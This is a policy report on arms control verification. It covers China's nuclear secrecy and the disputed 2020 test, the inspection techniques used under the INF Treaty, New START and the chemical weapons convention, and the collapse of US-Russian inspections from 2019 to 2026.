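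By April 2026 China had offered 30 facilities for safeguards, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They include power and research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a reactor fuel production line. China and the IAEA also worked out how to safeguard a new type of gas-cooled reactor.

The IAEA chooses which Chinese plants to inspect from those China offers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's conclusion for that year that nuclear material in the "selected facilities" had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn by China as its safeguards agreement allows. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear commitments, classes China's adoption of the Additional Protocol as partial.

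China has become more secretive about its civilian plutonium. Under guidelines published in 1998, nine countries report each year how much plutonium they have separated from used civilian reactor fuel. This plutonium can also be used in weapons. China declared 13.8 kilograms for the end of 2010 and 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016. It submitted the 2016 figure in September 2017, but by March 2026 it had filed none of the reports for 2017 through 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Russia, which declared 66.1 tonnes, and the United States both filed reports for 2024, though the United States skipped its report for 2023.

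The last amount China declared equaled only about 1 percent of the 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that the panel estimates China has. The reports mattered more because they let other governments see whether China was building up a civilian stock that it could later use for warheads. The guidelines are a political commitment, so China did not break a treaty when it stopped reporting, but it stopped while its arsenal was growing quickly.

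The sites China has opened to inspectors are mostly civilian. China declared or offered them in advance, and the inspectors work for an international organization. This is a useful precedent for monitoring listed commercial data centers, but not for checks on military compute. Because these features nearly always occur together, the record does not show which of them matters most to Beijing. An agreement that let American officials inspect Chinese commercial data centers would require a combination of site and inspector that China has not accepted before.

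### Warheads, bases and three-way talks

China reveals some things about its nuclear forces. It has exchanged notices of missile launches with Russia under a 2009 agreement, and it warned the United States and others before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A year later it paraded new land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles through Beijing. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing that it had abandoned when it was 85 percent built. In each case, China chose what to show, and no one had the right to demand more.

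In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy for arms control, said he was interested in an agreement limiting every American, Russian and Chinese warhead, including those in storage. The Japan Times (2020) noted that this would require very intrusive verification. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but inspectors would probably have to enter storage sites to count the warheads there. The newspaper quoted Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear analyst, as saying that Beijing viewed the American push as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile."

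American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Robert Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says China holds more broadly that governments should not separate nuclear issues from the rest of their relationship. In *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025), he says that in 2023 American officials wanted to manage competition and reduce nuclear risks, while Chinese officials wanted more cooperation and less competition.

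China still rejects talks with the United States and Russia on cutting arsenals. In its April 2026 report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join such talks at this stage. In Shenzhen that November, the three countries' presidents promised a risk-reduction dialogue, which is a smaller commitment because it need not involve limits or inspections.

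### The Chinese case for secrecy

The main military argument is that secrecy protects a small force. A Chinese technical expert explains this in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. For years after China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, it had so few that an enemy might have hoped to destroy them all at once. China protected them by refusing to disclose the number, which the expert calls "quantitative ambiguity." An attacker that had found 20 missiles and could destroy them all might expect to escape retaliation if it knew China had only 20, but it would have to worry about another ten if China might have 30.

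As American sensors improved, hiding the total was no longer enough, and China put more missiles on trucks and submarines. These weapons survive by being hard to find, so revealing their locations could be even more dangerous than revealing their number. China has also built about 320 missile silos, which are visible in commercial satellite images. *China urges US to fulfill nuclear disarmament responsibility after Pentagon report* (Cash 2025) describes an American estimate that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into silos. An inspector who looked inside would learn which silos were empty, and an attacker who had that information could ignore them.

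Chinese officials also argue that intentions matter more than numbers. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance." Their main example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They want openness to be voluntary and to depend on each country's circumstances. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) interprets this as a rejection of calls for China to disclose what its forces can do and where they are.

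The argument has some merit, since a warhead count does not show what the owner plans to do with the warheads. But inspectors cannot check a promise about future behavior, and a government could abandon it overnight. China itself wants the United States and Russia to go beyond promises and make deep cuts that are legally binding, irreversible and verifiable.

China's other condition is that the countries with the largest arsenals reduce them first. Outside experts estimate that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and Rust counts only 24 of them as deployed. If China, the United States and Russia had all accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China would have given up its secrecy without having to cut anything, and it would have gained little because its rivals were already under that limit. China's refusal of those terms is therefore reasonable. But Chinese officials say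 only that they will join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe," without saying how low the other arsenals must go, which lets them postpone the decision indefinitely.

Many Chinese strategists also distrust arms control because of how it began. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recalls in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that Washington, Moscow and London tried to bring China into their partial test ban in 1963, before it had tested a bomb. When China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Wu says this ban locked China's weapons program at a low technical level. Chinese officials concluded from this history that stronger countries first finish their own programs and then write rules to restrain others.

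Chinese experts study inspection despite this distrust. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) uses publicly available sources to examine mainstream Chinese thinking and practice. The foreign ministry reports long-term Chinese research on verification methods and supports a technical expert group on verification in Geneva. But it opposes a universal model and wants each method to belong to a specific treaty. China has not joined any treaty limiting its nuclear forces, so this research does not commit it to accept an inspection.

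### The disputed test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its test-ban obligations. China denied the accusations and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. In October 2025, President Trump had ordered American testing to resume.

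The American evidence includes a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that American officials traced it to Lop Nor, about 720 kilometers away. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called it "a probable explosion" after comparing the signal with those of earlier explosions and earthquakes. *U.S. Alleges 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test, Monitor Says System Detected No Blast* (Particle.news) reports that Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

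Floyd's statement does not rule out a small test. By a common formula for explosions in hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of TNT. DiNanno accused China of muffling its tests, and exploding a device in a large underground cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. A muffled explosion of several hundred tons could therefore cause the same tremor, but so could a small earthquake. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, noted in February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge, although it fitted earlier suspicions among independent experts.

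If the test ban had been in force in 2020, the United States could have used the seismic record to request an inspection while radioactive gas from any explosion was still detectable. By the time DiNanno spoke, that gas would have decayed to almost nothing. Even if the treaty took effect now, inspectors would probably have to rely on drilling and would need to know where.

Sensors on Chinese territory have not settled suspicions of secret nuclear testing. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes a June 2020 report in which the State Department complained that China frequently blocked data from its monitoring stations. If so, China can limit what others learn even from stations it agreed to host.

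### Whether the reluctance will fade

China has not always closed its most sensitive nuclear sites to foreigners, which suggests that its secrecy is not cultural and fixed. In the early 1990s it invited American nuclear scientists to its weapons laboratory and test site and showed them various facilities, according to the expert writing for Brookings. The United States had said it was willing to host a return visit in Nevada, then refused. Scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these ended after a congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The expert says that Chinese organizers have worried ever since that Washington will again block reciprocal visits.

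Wu attributes China's secrecy to being the weaker nuclear power. Soviet leader Khrushchev also feared that inspectors would reveal how weak his forces were, which supports this explanation. But military weakness does not explain every Chinese decision. China showed Americans its test site when its arsenal was very small, although a guided tour reveals much less than a count of missiles.

China has not so far become more open as its nuclear arsenal has grown. Wu cites estimates that the arsenal increased from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. Over the same decade, China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium and suspended talks with Washington, and its 2025 white paper repeated the old doctrine on transparency.

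Wu argues that Chinese strategists care less about the number of warheads than about how many would survive an American attack and get through American missile defenses. They still worry about this, partly because of the planned Golden Dome missile defense system. The concern is reasonable, but it makes Wu's explanation hard to disprove, because China can point to a new American program each time its own forces grow. Rust is more hopeful that China will become willing to discuss reducing nuclear risks as it gains confidence in its forces.

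Old beliefs may also persist after the conditions that produced them have changed. The Soviet Union, for example, kept inspectors out of its missile bases for years after it had built a large force. The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) argues that Chinese strategists are mostly unfamiliar with arms control and doubt that it could make relations with Washington more stable. Wu thinks they could learn otherwise through dialogue with foreign experts, but the Pentagon stopped supporting semi-official talks of this kind in 2019.

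Weakness explains China's record better than culture does, but that does not justify expecting inspections soon. Peach (2026) cites a forecast that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030. If growing confidence does change Chinese policy, China would more likely start by signing a launch-notification agreement with Washington, like the one it already has with Moscow, than by inviting inspectors to count warheads.

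## How inspectors are kept away from unrelated secrets

For years, American and Russian inspectors counted the nuclear warheads on each other's missiles without the host ever having to show them an uncovered warhead. Detailed rules specified where inspectors could go, what they could bring and what the host could cover. These rules made the visits tolerable to both militaries, but each rule left gaps that a cheater could use.

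### Site lists and yearly quotas

INF inspectors could visit only places listed in the treaty's data annex, and could look only for missiles the treaty banned. Lajoie counted 133 inspectable Soviet activities. Short-notice visits fell from 20 a year in the first three years to 15 a year in the next five and 10 a year in the last five. If the Americans had chosen sites at random, a given Soviet site would have had about a 15 percent chance of a visit in the first year and a 77 percent chance over all 13 years.

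New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (Type Two). Neither side always used them quickly. An October count from the treaty's second year, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, shows 14 inspections by the United States and 12 by Russia.

A quota limits how much a rival can learn and how often a base has to stop work. But inspectors could visit only listed sites, so each side still relied on its satellites to find missiles elsewhere in the country. Even at a listed site, New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* barred inspectors from examining a missile on a road between two separate parts of the site until it arrived at one of them.

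### Counting warheads under covers

At a missile base, New START inspectors checked how many warheads a particular missile carried. Within an hour of learning which base they had chosen, the host had to stop moving missiles out of it and stop fitting or removing warheads. The inspectors then picked a missile and watched the host open its launcher. The host could take the missile's front section to a closed room and prepare it out of their sight, but the inspectors could first check that the room contained no other warheads and then watch or seal the exits.

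The host put a cover over each warhead and could also cover the platform that held them. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes, from no more than five meters away. The inspectors could then search the room for warheads the host had removed. They learned the number of warheads, but not their exact shape or how the host had mounted them.

Under START I, inspectors on the same kind of visit checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START had them check the actual number, which revealed more about how the other side had loaded its missiles.

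A cover large enough to disguise a warhead may also be large enough to hide a second one. Inspectors could therefore measure hard covers before the host fitted them. A US Department of Defense document describes a Russian cover for the SS-25 missile that was 229 centimeters long and 132 centimeters across at the rear. Russia agreed to extra measurements and seals so that inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed the cover's configuration during installation.

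Inspectors could not tell a covered warhead from a dummy, but this mattered little, because a dummy would only count toward the host's warhead limit. Warheads in storage were a bigger gap, because New START did not limit them and the host could mount them on its missiles after the inspectors left.

Sometimes a missile also carried objects that the host said were not nuclear. The host could prove this with a neutron detector, since plutonium emits neutrons. The escorts took two readings of the natural background, at least 50 meters from the missile's front section, and averaged them to get B. They then took two readings at the object. The object passed if its average was no higher than:

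B + 4√B

With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. Chance would push a non-nuclear object over the limit about once in 30,000 tests. Inspectors could see the actual readings because an object without nuclear material has no nuclear secrets for a neutron detector to reveal. The host could also shield the detector from the real warheads nearby. The test is much worse at detecting uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium.

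### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The American monitors at Votkinsk had to establish whether any banned SS-20 missiles were leaving a plant they could not enter. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometer perimeter and watched the exits. When a railcar large enough to hold the missile came out, they measured the car, went inside it and measured the canister. They could have a canister opened and look inside eight times a year.

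Even then, the American inspectors could not easily see past the third stage of the permitted SS-25 to the second. They needed to measure the second stage because the first stages of the SS-25 and the SS-20 were physically similar. According to Harahan, the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 meters long and the SS-20's was 2.87, a slightly larger difference than the six inches Lajoie mentioned. The Americans therefore brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which could measure the second stage through the railcar and the canister. It was meant to detect an SS-20 hidden inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25.

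For the Soviet Union, this meant letting a rival X-ray one of its most modern missiles. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to several operating procedures, including how the Americans would store data on magnetic tape. On 1 March they refused to send a loaded railcar through the machine. The Americans watched the car until 9 March, when plant staff opened the canister for them and then took the missile away without an X-ray. Two more missiles followed the same day.

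US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. CargoScan was working by the end of March, almost 21 months after the monitors had arrived. The treaty had authorized the machine from the start, but the two governments still had to settle much of their argument about secrets later.

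At Magna, the Americans had to protect the rest of the factory complex, which also produced motors for the MX and Trident missiles. Hercules, the company that ran it, put a double fence around the plant that had made Pershing II motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed in and out each week. Soviet monitors watched every one that left, but they measured cargo only if it was at least as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters wide. They chose not to install an X-ray machine.

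Portal monitoring cannot detect missiles assembled elsewhere or parts too small to count. Lajoie conceded that a cheater was unlikely to choose the one Soviet plant where 30 Americans lived. But that plant had the tools and workers to build SS-20s, and without the monitors it could have kept making them under cover of legal SS-25 production.

### Equipment the host can inspect

Inspectors' instruments could also collect secrets, so New START specified what a team could bring, down to two pocket calculators and ten flashlights. The host could impound anything it thought could do more than the inspection required. Before an inspecting country first used its radiation detectors, it had to give the host one of each model to buy or examine. The host then had 30 days to decide whether to permit them.

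Escorts took photographs on the inspectors' behalf. If a question arose about an object, the inspectors and escorts agreed on the angle, and the escorts took the picture with the host's camera and printed copies for both sides to sign. This gave the inspectors a record of the disputed object without letting them photograph whatever stood behind it.

Equipment supplied by the host creates the opposite risk, because the host could rig it. When inspectors used the host's satellite receivers to confirm that they were at the right missile silo, they first tested the receivers at two places with known coordinates, one chosen by each side. The inspectors then kept the receivers sealed until they reached the silo. The test would expose a crude fake, but it might miss a receiver rigged to work correctly during the test and wrongly afterwards.

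### Machines that answer only yes or no

Covers work when inspectors need to count objects, but not when they need to know what an object is made of, because the measurements that would show this can also reveal a weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that takes such measurements, keeps them inside and displays only whether the object meets an agreed condition.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to be able to confirm that plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones. Some of this material was still in warhead parts, whose shape, mass and composition were secret. Many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping such countries build them.

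An inspector would ask whether a closed container held more than a set amount of weapon-grade plutonium. The host would put the container in a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. One would measure gamma rays, whose energies show the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. In weapon-grade material this ratio is low, and the project used 0.1 as the limit. The other detector would count neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240 and so indicate how much of it is present.

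Together these readings give the total mass. Suppose the neutrons indicate 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays indicate a ratio of 0.06. The container then holds 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or about 2.1 kilograms of plutonium in all. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, a green light comes on. A container with 4 kilograms would produce the same green light, so the inspector would not learn how much plutonium the designers had used.

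Both sides have to trust the machine. The host needs to know that it does not secretly store or transmit the readings, and the inspector needs to know that it has no hidden switch that turns the light green. Testing it on an unclassified piece of plutonium and building several copies so the inspector can pick one to take apart both help. But once a machine has measured a real weapon part, the host has good reason not to let the inspector take that machine away to examine it.

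American scientists demonstrated a prototype to Russian colleagues at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component. The engineering was fairly advanced when the initiative ended two years later, although the problem of mutual trust remained. Politics seems to have been the more important obstacle. The Bush and Putin governments were less interested in the project than their predecessors. Neither country signed the drafted verification agreement, and no treaty obliged them to submit the material. The arms treaty that the two presidents signed in May 2002 included no inspections of its own.

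An information barrier would also have been limited to testing what the host presented. A green light would not have shown that the plutonium came from a warhead or that the host had no more elsewhere. Not knowing whether the plutonium came from a warhead was tolerable for the initiative's purpose, since any weapon-grade plutonium under IAEA seal would be unavailable for new bombs. It would be a serious gap in a treaty that required states to dismantle a certain number of warheads.

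### Managed access and its timetable

In a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons ban, inspectors ask whether a particular place is involved in a violation. The host protects its secrets by negotiating how to show them that it is not, rather than by restricting them to a list of permitted sites. The convention's verification annex sets a deadline for each step at an undeclared site.

| Hours after the team reaches the country | Latest point for each step |
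|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns the location |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host proposes another boundary if it rejects the one requested |
| 36 | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 | The host gives the team access inside |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless both sides extend it |

Managed access lets a military base or a drug company cover sensitive items and limit sampling to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. But the delays give a violator time to remove papers and small items. Inspectors at the boundary may check departing trucks, but not people or private cars. Large production equipment is much harder to remove in five days, and traces of nerve agents can remain in soil for years. The procedure is therefore better suited to finding a factory than a few flasks in a laboratory.

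### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the chemical weapons ban took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request has become public since. The organization's staff cannot begin any investigation unless a state asks, as the head of the OPCW (2025) reminded its members that October.

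The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but it was not enough to prevent repeated chemical attacks in Syria. Greengarden (2020) argued in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that states should have requested an inspection after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people.

The OPCW's explanation is that governments have found other tools more suitable. It says challenge inspections were designed for a different security and political environment, and members now ask for missions tailored to each case. Its staff have carried out such missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia. Tailored missions make sense after an attack or a poisoning, when the victim's government usually wants investigators to come and the main evidence is where the victims were.

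It does less to explain why nobody has used the procedure against a suspected secret program, whose owner will not invite inspectors. Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018) reports that in November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW, speaking at a meeting of the organization's members, accused Iran of failing to declare a plant for filling chemical bombs and of seeking banned munitions. The United States could have asked for an inspection but did not.

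The most likely reason in such cases is that a request is risky for the accuser. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing after a five-day wait, they will seem to have cleared a government that may have moved the evidence. A public accusation avoids these risks but does not resolve the dispute.

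Governments can also use the convention's clarification procedure. The state that receives a request has ten days to answer, but it does not have to admit anyone. France and other states used the procedure in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, has asked for experts to visit Russia instead of demanding an inspection in Ukraine. In September 2026 its envoy said that talks with the OPCW were continuing but involved many political considerations (РИА Новости, *Россия продолжает диалог с ОЗХО по визиту экспертов, заявил постпред*, 2026). By November Moscow expected the visit in 2027 (Фенин, *Следствие везли*, 2026). Such a visit would let Russia present its own evidence without setting a precedent for compulsory inspections that others could use against it.

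Poor preparation may add to governments' reluctance. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies inspectors could use. These gaps could delay a team, but they probably do not explain almost three decades without a request. A government that badly wanted an inspection could still ask for one, and the OPCW trains inspectors every year to carry one out.

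## How US–Russian inspections ended after 2019

American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's nuclear bases in early 2020. Several agreements that had given one country access to the other's territory ended between 2019 and 2026. In some cases, the visits had stopped years before the treaty ended.

| Agreement | When inspections or flights stopped | What happened to the treaty |
|---|---|---|
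| INF Treaty | 2001, on schedule | Lapsed on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2020 between the United States and Russia | United States left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021 |
| Treaty on conventional forces in Europe | 2007 in Russia | Russia left in November 2023 |
| Comprehensive test ban | Never began | Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| New START | March 2020 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

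### The INF Treaty

INF inspections ended in 2001, when the 13 years allowed for them ran out. The ban on the missiles was permanent, and each side then had to check compliance with satellites and other intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729.

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and Moscow said the 9M729 could fly only 480. American intelligence officials said Russia had first fired it well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, a kind of test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. They said Russia then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Neither set of tests looked like a violation by itself, but together they would have let Russia develop a banned missile.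 Moscow made accusations of its own, mainly that American missile defense launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers what it said were the missile's launcher and container. This could not settle the dispute, because a missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, which nobody can judge from a container. The old INF inspections would have had the same difficulty, because inspectors had identified known missiles by measuring them, and this one was new and its range was in dispute.

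President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the National Security Archive. Trump also objected that China, which the treaty did not bind, was free to build the missiles it banned. Sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the United States test-fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test gave some support to Russia's complaint that the Romanian launchers could fire such missiles, but it did not show that they could do so without changes.

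### Open Skies and conventional forces

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 put into practice a version of Eisenhower's 1955 proposal. Its members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory at short notice, and any member could obtain the pictures. The United States complained that Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, and barred flights near Russia's border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by limiting flights over Hawaii, and Russia complained about those limits.

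The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington, and left in December 2021 after failing to get the assurances it wanted. The United States lost little information because its satellites could already photograph Russia in greater detail. Its allies lost more, since many of them had no such satellites. The United States and its allies also lost a source of photographs they could show in public without revealing what their intelligence services could see.

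The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and let members inspect one another's bases. Russia suspended it in December 2007 and admitted no inspectors under it after that. NATO members had refused to ratify an updated version until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova, while Russia said that NATO's expansion had made the old limits unfair. When Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, NATO members suspended the treaty.

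### Russia's test-ban decision

Russia's parliament voted in October 2023 to withdraw ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira explain in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that Russian officials presented this as a response to the American failure to ratify, and warned that Russia was ready to test if the United States did. Russia remains a signatory and has kept its national laws implementing the treaty.

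This decision made inspections less likely, though it didn't end any, because none can take place until the ban is in force. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty first, nine now haven't, up from eight. In February 2026 the United States repeated an older accusation that Russia had secretly carried out very small nuclear explosions. The treaty's sensors can reliably identify the cause of an event only above about 500 tonnes of TNT, so inspectors might help to resolve a dispute about smaller explosions. But the United States isn't trying to bring the treaty into force either. In 2025 it cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting it.

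### What New START had produced by 2023

By 1 February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START, sent each other 25,449 notifications, exchanged data 42 times and held 19 meetings of the treaty's joint commission, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in a legal journal.

All 328 inspections took place before the pandemic. Each country was allowed 18 a year, which comes to 324 between them in the treaty's first nine years, so they must have used nearly all of their quotas. The Arms Control Association put the total in February 2018 at 252, exactly seven years of full quotas. Neither Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 nor the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile appears to have reduced the number of inspections.

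The United States and Russia notified each other of changes such as a missile's move from a base to a repair plant. They had exchanged about 14,700 of these notifications by early 2018, or nearly six a day, and they kept up that rate for the next five years, even though inspections stopped for almost three of those years.

### From a pause to a refusal, 2020–2022

In March 2020 Washington and Moscow agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the Trump administration offered a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Presidents Biden and Putin then extended the treaty for five years without those conditions.

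*Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that the two governments began discussing how to restart inspections in mid-2021 but did not reach an agreement. The State Department nevertheless certified in early 2022 that Russia was complying with the treaty. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who had worked on earlier arms treaties, criticized this approach in *Trust Without Verification* (2022). Schneider had a point about the warheads, since no American had counted those on a Russian missile for about two years.

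After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States suspended talks with Russia on a future treaty. According to Wan's *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, both governments still exchanged data on their forces that March and September and gave notice of missile launches. In June the United States declined to renew the pause in inspections, and in August it told Russia it intended to send an inspection team.

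Russia responded by temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. The *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave mainly practical reasons. Sanctions had ended normal flights between the two countries, American allies had closed their airspace to Russian planes, and Russian crews had trouble getting transit visas. The ministry argued that American inspectors faced none of these obstacles, so restarting inspections would give Washington an unfair advantage. It also cited the risk of COVID-19 in the United States. It promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems.

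The United States answered that its sanctions did not stop Russian inspectors from coming and that it was ready to receive them. It also argued that the treaty's exemption clause applied to specific conditions at specific sites, and that Russia had not named any.

The closed airspace was an obstacle, but probably not the main one. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), Russia had not given notice of an inspection since 25 February 2020. It could have tested the American assurances by announcing a visit. The two sides could also have discussed travel at a joint commission meeting planned for late November 2022 in Cairo, but Russia called it off shortly before it was due to start and blamed the state of relations with Washington.

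### Suspension and countermeasures, 2023

In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the commission meeting. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks before Russia returned.

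Putin also gave a security reason, calling it nonsense to admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine attack Russian aviation, according to Meduza's live report of the speech, *Mr. Putin, the mic is yours* (2023). Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases in December 2022. Coe and Vaynman's model describes this kind of danger, but bombers stand in the open, where American satellites can photograph them far more often than inspectors could visit. Russia had already blocked the inspections in August, four months before the strikes, so the strikes can't explain its first refusal.

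Russia's Foreign Ministry defended the suspension on legal grounds, arguing that American efforts to defeat Russia amounted to a fundamental change in the circumstances under which it had signed the treaty. It also accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's limits. Russia had already complained about submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers that the United States had converted so that they no longer counted toward those limits, saying it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. The United States denied any breach and called the suspension legally invalid.

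Russia stopped sending data and most notifications on 28 February, but said it would respect the numerical limits and keep announcing missile launches. The United States then withheld its own information in stages:

| Date in 2023 | American step |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Withheld its twice-yearly data on bases, missiles and warheads |
| 15 May | Published its overall totals, a small part of that data |
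| 1 June | Stopped sending most notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld missile test data |

American officials said these steps were reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but Russia still did not comply. By June each side could rely only on its own intelligence, the other's promise to stay within the limits, and the launch notices that older agreements required.

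### What the United States could no longer check

Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Adding two to a single missile would have broken it.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated that analysts had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit, however, and might have gone slightly over it for part of the year. The department could not certify that Russia was complying, but it judged that the violations did not threaten American national security.

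Satellites cannot show how many warheads are on a missile inside a silo or a submarine. Russia had declared the number of warheads for each base and, when inspectors arrived, for each deployed missile there. The Americans could check at most ten missiles a year, but Russia could not know in advance which declarations they would check. The report acknowledged that some uncertainty would have remained even with inspections and data.

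### Expiry and the months since

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. His offer would not have brought back inspections. Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

The State Department's findings suggest that such a promise would still have had some value, since the United States could probably have detected a large Russian buildup without inspectors. A few dozen extra warheads would have been much harder to detect. This might still have met the 1960s standard of adequate verification.

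When New START expired on 5 February 2026, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. The next day, in the speech in which he accused China of secret tests, DiNanno complained that New START had left out Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons, and said that a future agreement must also deal with China's growing arsenal. He added that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

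American and Russian representatives had meanwhile discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but Washington did not. The American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) described it in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* as a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic while the two sides talked. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

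Little followed. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva told Sputnik that Washington had let the treaty lapse because it wanted to be free to expand its forces (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). When the six months ran out in August, the newspaper Kommersant quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. By late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

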